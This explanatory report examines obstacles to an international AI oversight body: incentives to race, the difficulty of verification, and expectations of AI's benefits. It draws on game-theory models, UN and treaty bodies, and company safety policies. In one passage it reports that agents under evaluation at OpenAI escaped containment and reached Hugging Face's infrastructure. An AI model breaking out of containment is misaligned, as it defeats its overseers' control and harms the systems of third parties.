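# Why an international body for AI development is hard to create: incentives, verification and the public view of AI as beneficial

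## What would an international body for AI development do, and what exists today?

An international body for AI development would be an organisation through which states jointly oversee how companies and governments build the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a panel of scientists that writes a yearly report to an agency whose inspectors could enter a data centre and order a project to stop. Since 2023, heads of government, the UN Secretary-General and leaders of several AI companies have called for a body closer to the inspection agency. States have meanwhile created a number of weaker institutions, closer to the scientific panel. As of early December 2026, no international organisation has the power to inspect or limit the development of an advanced AI system.

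### How developers build a frontier model

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Well-known chatbots and "agents", programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, run on frontier models. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a fairly short program combines with a user's input to produce an output.

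The weights start as random values. In a training run, the program takes some text, predicts the next fragment of a word, compares its prediction with the actual fragment and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer or a person can score, until it follows instructions and works through problems reasonably well.

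All of this takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

For example, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. If each AI chip, a processor designed for such calculations, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 17 days. The largest frontier training runs use many times more computation.

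Running the finished model, or inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does. It needs roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of the reply, and a single server with a handful of chips can do it. The weights are also easy to move. At two bytes each, 100 billion of them take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control.

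A training run is easier for an inspector to detect than a finished model because it uses thousands of chips in large buildings for weeks. A rule could apply to any run above a chosen amount of compute (a compute threshold).

### From scientific reports to joint development

The tasks that states could give an international body differ mostly in how much they interfere in a country's own affairs. Scientific assessment interferes least. Experts review existing research and tell governments what it supports, and a state that accepts this gives up little beyond the ability to claim ignorance. A forum where governments meet regularly requires staff time and travel. A powerful state that joins one also gives up some control over the agenda, since small countries get the same seat.

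Common standards require a bigger concession from states, but a limited one. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a study group that writes security standards, and its work items on AI agents have grown from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. Such standards can specify how an agent proves its identity or what records it must leave, but they cannot determine who has to comply, who checks compliance, or what the penalty is. Adoption is voluntary, but a state that adopts them gives up some freedom to write different rules for its own market, and its companies may have to rebuild products around a rival's design.

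Incident reporting would require states to share information that is not public. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that gave other governments a full account of such an event would reveal which safeguards had failed. It would also reveal how good its companies' agents are at breaking into computers, which a rival's military would want to know. Even so, some people see incident reporting as a promising place to start. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who thinks countries might manage to work together to detect incidents and share information about them.

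An inspecting body goes further because it can check for itself whether states or firms keep agreed rules. A state that admits inspectors no longer has sole knowledge of what happens on its territory. They may come close to unreleased models, customers' data and military work, since the same chips and often the same models serve both civilian and military purposes (known as dual use). The state also loses the option of cheating secretly, which it might gladly give up, but only if its rivals lose that option too.

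Binding limits and licences take away a government's freedom to decide whether an AI system is built. Under a limit, a government might have to forgo a system that its companies could build and its military wants. Under a licensing scheme, an outside authority would decide case by case. Limits also need inspection, since countries would otherwise have to trust each other to comply, and inspectors need an agreed rule to check against.

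Joint development would mean one project in which states pool their chips, researchers and model weights. What a state would give up depends heavily on how advanced its own AI development is. A country in the lead would lose that lead, and its companies would lose their main product. A country far behind would mostly give up the hope of an independent programme, and it would gain access to something it could not have built. All of them would have to agree on who controls the result.

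Sharing the benefits of AI is a popular function that does not fit on this scale. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) lists access to those benefits as one of four categories of proposals, alongside scientific understanding, norms and standards, and collective security. Sharing the benefits requires donors to give money or technology, but it takes no control away from the countries that receive them. Most governments can therefore support it easily, and it is a function of nearly every body that exists today.

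### The 2023 proposal for an "IAEA for superintelligence"

The best-known plan for an inspecting body came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and one of the companies the body would inspect. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. *Governance of superintelligence* argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning future systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

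The authority the founders proposed would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how tightly they had to secure it. The founders thought tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible. They also mentioned two ways to coordinate the leading projects. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could cap the yearly growth in frontier capability in an agreement backed by the new organisation. On the scale above, the proposal ranges from inspection to joint development.

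Under the proposal, models below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and national governments could follow. The founders did not say where the threshold should lie or what would happen to a state that refused entry. The outcome of a treaty negotiation would probably depend on these two points.

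UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. By March 2024, however, Klein and Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and no central authority, like the one for climate change. This lets coalitions act on one issue without waiting for agreement on all the others, but it may leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one body can turn to another or found its own.

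That forecast has held up fairly well, but the idea of one strong institution persists. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which included a request that UN members explore a body that could enable verification (gathering and checking evidence that a party is keeping an agreement).

### What states have actually built

The UN's part began in 2023, when Guterres convened an advisory body. In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August.

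The resolution sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The resolution does not authorize either one to demand information from developers or inspect their facilities.

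The United States opposed even this. When the 40 names came before the Assembly in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

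The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and a fuller one should follow in 2027. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the preliminary report found that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems. The report said the institutions that could do so for them "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. According to the same report, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. An inspecting body that neither country joined could therefore reach about a tenth of that computing power.

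The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary appeared on 8 September. At the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, the co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" among governments, which would go further than a summary but fall well short of rules. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the breadth that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder.

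Outside the UN, governments have held a series of AI summits, first in Britain in November 2023 and then in South Korea, France and India. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which are technical offices that test models. These institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Some of them examine models before release, largely by agreement with the developers.

Two treaties also exist. One is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. It excludes national security and defence.

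The newer treaty, which governments signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, founds the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) notes that the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat.

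| Body or instrument | Main function | Members | Legal force | Power to inspect | State of play, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific assessment | 40 experts from 37 countries | None; reports may not prescribe policy | None | Preliminary report out in July 2026; fuller report due in 2027 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum | Open to all UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society | None | None | First session July 2026; second in May 2027 |
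| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, including the US but not China | None; voluntary | None of its own | Active since November 2024 |
| AI summits | Forum, declarations | Governments and companies that the host invites | None; voluntary pledges | None | Four main summits, most recently in India |
| Council of Europe convention | Common legal principles | Signatories include the US, UK, EU, Canada and Japan | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | None; a conference of the parties follows implementation | Open for signature; needs five ratifications to take effect |
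| WAICO | Standards, capacity-building | 38 founding members | Treaty, binding on members once in force | No inspection organ | Preparing to become fully operational |

Most of the entries are at the least intrusive end of the scale. States have created several bodies for scientific assessment and several forums, and they have started work on standards. Incident reporting is supported by some, but there is no global system for it. No international body exists for inspection, binding limits on frontier development or joint development. The two treaties fit this pattern because a treaty can be legally binding without being intrusive. The Council of Europe convention can bind a government in law and still not cover its military programmes or most of what private developers do.

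The stronger functions in the table may still come, since international regimes often start with science and discussion and acquire powers later, and three years is not long. The General Assembly can revisit the panel and the Dialogue during its 2027–28 session. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the review might give them more power to work on norms and principles, but he did not mention inspection. The American vote of February 2026 also suggests that time is not the only obstacle, because the United States voted against a body that can only summarise research.

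Three obstacles might explain why no international body performs the functions that would demand the most of states. The first is incentives. Rival states and rival companies may each do better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The second is verification. States have little reason to accept a limit if they cannot tell whether others are keeping it, and an inspection thorough enough to show this may expose secrets that no government will share. The third is the public view of AI as beneficial.

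The third is that AI is useful, or at least that people and governments expect it to be. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would be difficult partly "because the upsides are so tremendous". The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, reflected this to some extent. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they don't measure opinion more widely, but governments' priorities matter because governments would have to sign a treaty.

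## Why would states that fear the risks still race?

A government can consider advanced AI dangerous and still decide that building it is safer than holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If American leaders consider either Chinese outcome as bad as losing control themselves, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

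The example treats China's decision as fixed, but China would be watching the United States and making a similar calculation. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other, capture much of the disagreement about AI. They have different implications for what an international body would need to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or to race. The numbers below are illustrative. They show how much each state values an outcome after taking the risk of disaster into account, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

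| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust doesn't solve this, since A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

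*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these numbers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The paper first gives mutual racing a value of 2, as a supporter of racing might, and then lowers that to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so racing is still the better choice. Fear alone would change A's decision when B races only if A considered a joint race worse than being left behind.

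In the assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best of all:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects from B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, the expected values are:

holding back: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

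If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A state that is 60% confident its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat any military, and point out that this would also make racing dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would be a catastrophe for the state that built it, and the few people commanding it could overthrow their own government. Their payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold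 back if the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine. The trust needed therefore depends heavily on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint.

In an assurance game, an international body would mostly need to provide credible information about what each side is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to make cheating unprofitable.

### How reliable would inspection have to be?

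Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d, where "in time" means before the cheat has a lead it can use. The other state then resumes development, and both end up in a mutual race worth 1. If nobody catches the cheat in time, it gets 4. The expected value of cheating is:

1 × d + 4 × (1 − d) = 4 − 3d

Complying is worth 3, so it pays when d exceeds 1/3. The general condition is:

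d > (racing alone − mutual restraint) ÷ (racing alone − mutual racing)

Now suppose leaders believe that racing alone would bring a decisive and lasting lead, and value it at 10 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 10 − 9d, and complying is the better choice only when d exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. This belief more than doubles the standard that verification must meet, even though the inspectors and the chips are the same as before.

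*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the same condition in a more detailed model of a pause agreed by two countries. With illustrative values of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for cooperation and 1.0 for a race, the threshold is about a 32% chance of detection. At that threshold, a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time, but the odds are just poor enough to deter a rational government. A government that fears permanent defeat would probably want its rival's chance of success to be much lower. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

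The threat to resume development also has to be believable. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it stays paused, so it restarts. If it feared a race so much that it preferred to stay paused, the rival could cheat without consequences. A strong fear of AI can therefore make a state more willing to sign an agreement but less able to enforce it.

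*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a more hopeful calculation. If each side values winning at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. In a simple version of the arithmetic, where losing is worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the balance, so 10% is roughly the break-even point. This result depends on the value of winning being modest. If winning were worth five times the balance of power, the perceived risk would have to exceed 70%.

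### "Racing to the precipice" and later models

In the games above, a state either restrains itself or races, but real developers can also cut precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

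A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. On the other side, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The two effects balance when:

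s = µ ÷ (e × n)

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with µ = 1, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible gap in capability.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
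|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Teams know their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Teams know everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Enmity has a large effect, and so does going from two teams to five, which supports merging projects. The one exception is that extra teams make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then settle on a moderate level of care, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners.

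That result seems to count against inspection, which would show rivals how close they are, but the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms only race when this risk is low, and they slow down on their own when it is high. In between, either outcome can last. Hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. An agreement would rely on each side responding to what it learns about the other, so this model is probably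 the better guide to the effects of inspection.

Other models change who suffers from a disaster and how bad it can be. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster hurts only the participant that ignored safety. That assumption fits a faulty product better than losing control of a powerful system. The result about the number of teams has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

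*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the benefit of winning. Depending on the payoffs, both states pause, both race, each pauses only if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the weaker state races to overtake it. A race is most likely when the two are nearly equal. A pause is more feasible when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when there is more doubt that anyone can build superintelligence at all.

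The paper also argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Its evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of scientists and citizens more than those of the leaders who would decide. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

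### Relative gains and the security dilemma

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff, apart from the enmity term in the 2013 model. Rivals often also care about the gap between their payoffs, because a state that grows more slowly than its rival may have to give way to it later. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

Suppose each state in the assurance game subtracts some fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 4k, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. Once k is more than 1/4, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same change makes cheating harder to deter in the original prisoner's dilemma. With k at 1/2, inspectors would need about a 71% chance of catching a cheat in time, instead of 33%. With k at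 1, even perfect detection would only make cheating and complying equally good.

States' concern about their position relative to rivals helps explain why a simple freeze is difficult to negotiate. A freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power, which China might see as permanent inferiority. American officials would see a slowdown that let China catch up as giving away their lead. This concern matters less when the danger is extinction, since nobody cares about a gap with a rival if both are dead, but it matters more when leaders think a catastrophe is unlikely and defeat is a real possibility.

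Two states can also end up racing even when neither wants to get ahead. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state takes similar steps, and the first sees this as proof that it was right to worry. For example, a government might build a data centre to find weaknesses in its own networks. The same chips and models can find weaknesses in a rival's networks, and the rival can't see how the government is using them.

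*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), contains two opposite responses to this problem. Sarah Kreps points out that a state can count its rival's missiles, whereas AI progress happens in datasets, private code and commercial computing clusters. She thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that faster development with moderate openness might make conflict less likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners and leaves governments little time to handle a crisis.

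Kreps's argument depends on openness, which she admits is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be worse off. Speeding up without openness would give governments even less time to find out what their rivals are doing. Brundage's worry therefore seems more pressing until states agree on some form of verification.

### Is there a race with a decisive prize?

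In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, the argument for racing depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and somebody else is already racing or soon will be. They reject the conclusion and doubt the second and fourth assumptions in particular.

The best argument that a state could gain a decisive lead is that AI may speed up AI research. If each generation of systems helps to build a better one faster, a head start of a few months could grow into a gap that rivals cannot close. The leader could then use the systems to develop new weapons or disable its opponents' defences. Katzke and Futerman argue that the jump in military capability would have to be very rapid, since a gradual one would give others time to catch up or interfere, and that it would have to overcome nuclear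 deterrence.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals or overcome nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may bring little power, and that a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival. A large lead is difficult to keep, because followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leading ones or steal the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could still hide, move and disguise its weapons, and that an attacker could never properly test a plan to destroy them all at once.

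Gan's model suggests that a lead gained by cheating on a pause could be temporary. In its baseline, a follower that is six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. If the follower cheats undetected from the first day of a 36-month pause, it overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be decisive only if the follower could do something important while it was ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and different assumptions about how knowledge spreads would change them.

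A lead of a few months probably isn't decisive as long as rivals can copy, steal and catch up. This would be less certain if AI research accelerated sharply, because copying and stealing also take time. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that expectations about AGI can cause instability whatever the technology can really do. A government that wrongly values a lead at 10 will still demand inspection as reliable as it would if the lead were really worth 10.

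In 2020, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* found little sign that either the United States or China feared a surprise breakthrough to AGI by the other. It predicted that a prisoner's dilemma would take hold once states thought they could quickly reach a decisive advantage by spending much more. Chatham House, a British research institute, now describes something similar. It considers AGI or superintelligence the key goal of the competition, and says that the rivalry has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. Those who agree that this is the goal can point to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment.

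A company's plan is weak evidence of a government's aims, though, and states can compete for other things. Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the 2025 collection, count five separate AI "races" between the two countries. Competition over chips, exports or the use of AI in industry might be intense without letting the winner dominate the loser, and it would be easier to combine with limits on the most dangerous systems.

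One state that wants to win is enough to cause a race, even if the other would rather both held back. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and races too, since racing gives it 2 and holding back gives it 0. B would also race if it believed that A wanted to win, even if A did not.

Talk of a race could help to create one. If A is 70% confident that B will hold back, then in the assurance game holding back is worth 2.8 to A and racing 2.7. If a speech or a strategy document lowers A's confidence to 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025, but they noted that the rhetoric was moving in that direction and argued that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. One of their examples is a 2024 report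 by a US congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which would have given a Chinese official who read it a reason to recommend the same.

Talk matters much less if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side then races regardless of what the other says. Friendlier language would also help less than hostile language hurts, since a state can promise to hold back without giving anything up, and one that plans to cheat would make the same promise. Most of these models also treat each country as a single player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players but acknowledges that the real one may include private companies and smaller states. A government that decides to hold back would still have to get its own companies to do the same.

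## What keeps AI companies from slowing down, and do they want such a body?

Private companies do most frontier AI development in the United States, and many of their employees think it may have to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

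### What a pause would cost one company

As an illustration, suppose a company spends $3 billion a month on the chips and buildings it uses for training, and earns $4 billion a month from its models. If it stops training for two months, the idle equipment costs it $6 billion, minus whatever it recovers by using the chips for inference. If a rival releases a better model in that time and a tenth of the company's customers leave for a year, it loses another $4.8 billion in revenue. Customers can switch easily because most of them reach a model over the internet and can send the same request to a competitor.

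If a rule made every developer pause for the same two months, no rival would have a better model to offer, and most of the second loss would disappear. The company would still have to pay for the idle equipment.

Investors add to the pressure, since developers buy much of this equipment before they have the revenue to pay for it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has confidentially submitted a draft of the document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Buyers of those shares will want growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, but investors can still decline to buy its shares.

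A slowdown could also hurt the wider economy. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those stocks. Both figures are imprecise, because almost any large company can claim some connection with AI, but they suggest that a long pause would reduce the savings of many people who have never thought about frontier models.

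The further ahead a company is, the longer it can slow down without losing its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. But Axios reports that American companies and officials fear Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are closing the gap. If Alberto is right, the two leaders could slow down together without losing much to a third company, though each would still have to trust the other.

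Staff can push a company in either direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that recruits reward caution. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into this race and the race to develop AI faster at the same time. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

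### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest example of a company promising to stop and later deciding that it could not make that promise alone. The first version, Anthropic (2023), sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based loosely on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had a list of dangerous capabilities and a list of precautions. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause the work or delay the release if it became able to build more capable models before it could take the precautions for them.

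Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not treat a risk as acceptable merely because other companies' models posed it too, since that could start a race to the bottom. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company stressed that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally".

The pledge always had an exception, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent precautions.

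Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest precautions would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing:

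| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every close competitor can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
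| A close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation a race is most likely to produce. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. It refers to AI that could, for instance, make two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one year.

In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the main example, models passed the quick tests, but longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models had been released by the time they finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strongest precautions were more than any single company could manage. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently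 not possible". Williams and Freund add that a promise to pause at a threshold gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it.

People who follow the company disagree about how much the change matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would probably not have kept. They still worry that some of the eleven companies that had adopted similar policies since 2023 could use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without publishing the detailed risk reports that Anthropic added in exchange.

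The new policy also makes outside inspection more valuable. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it has "strong evidence" about them, and it expects that it will often lack the information to judge them. A body that could supply this evidence would put the commitment into effect without Anthropic having to change its policy.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach of Hugging Face in July had forced the company to pause training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped the later stage of training, in which a model practises on scored tasks, for two weeks for models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

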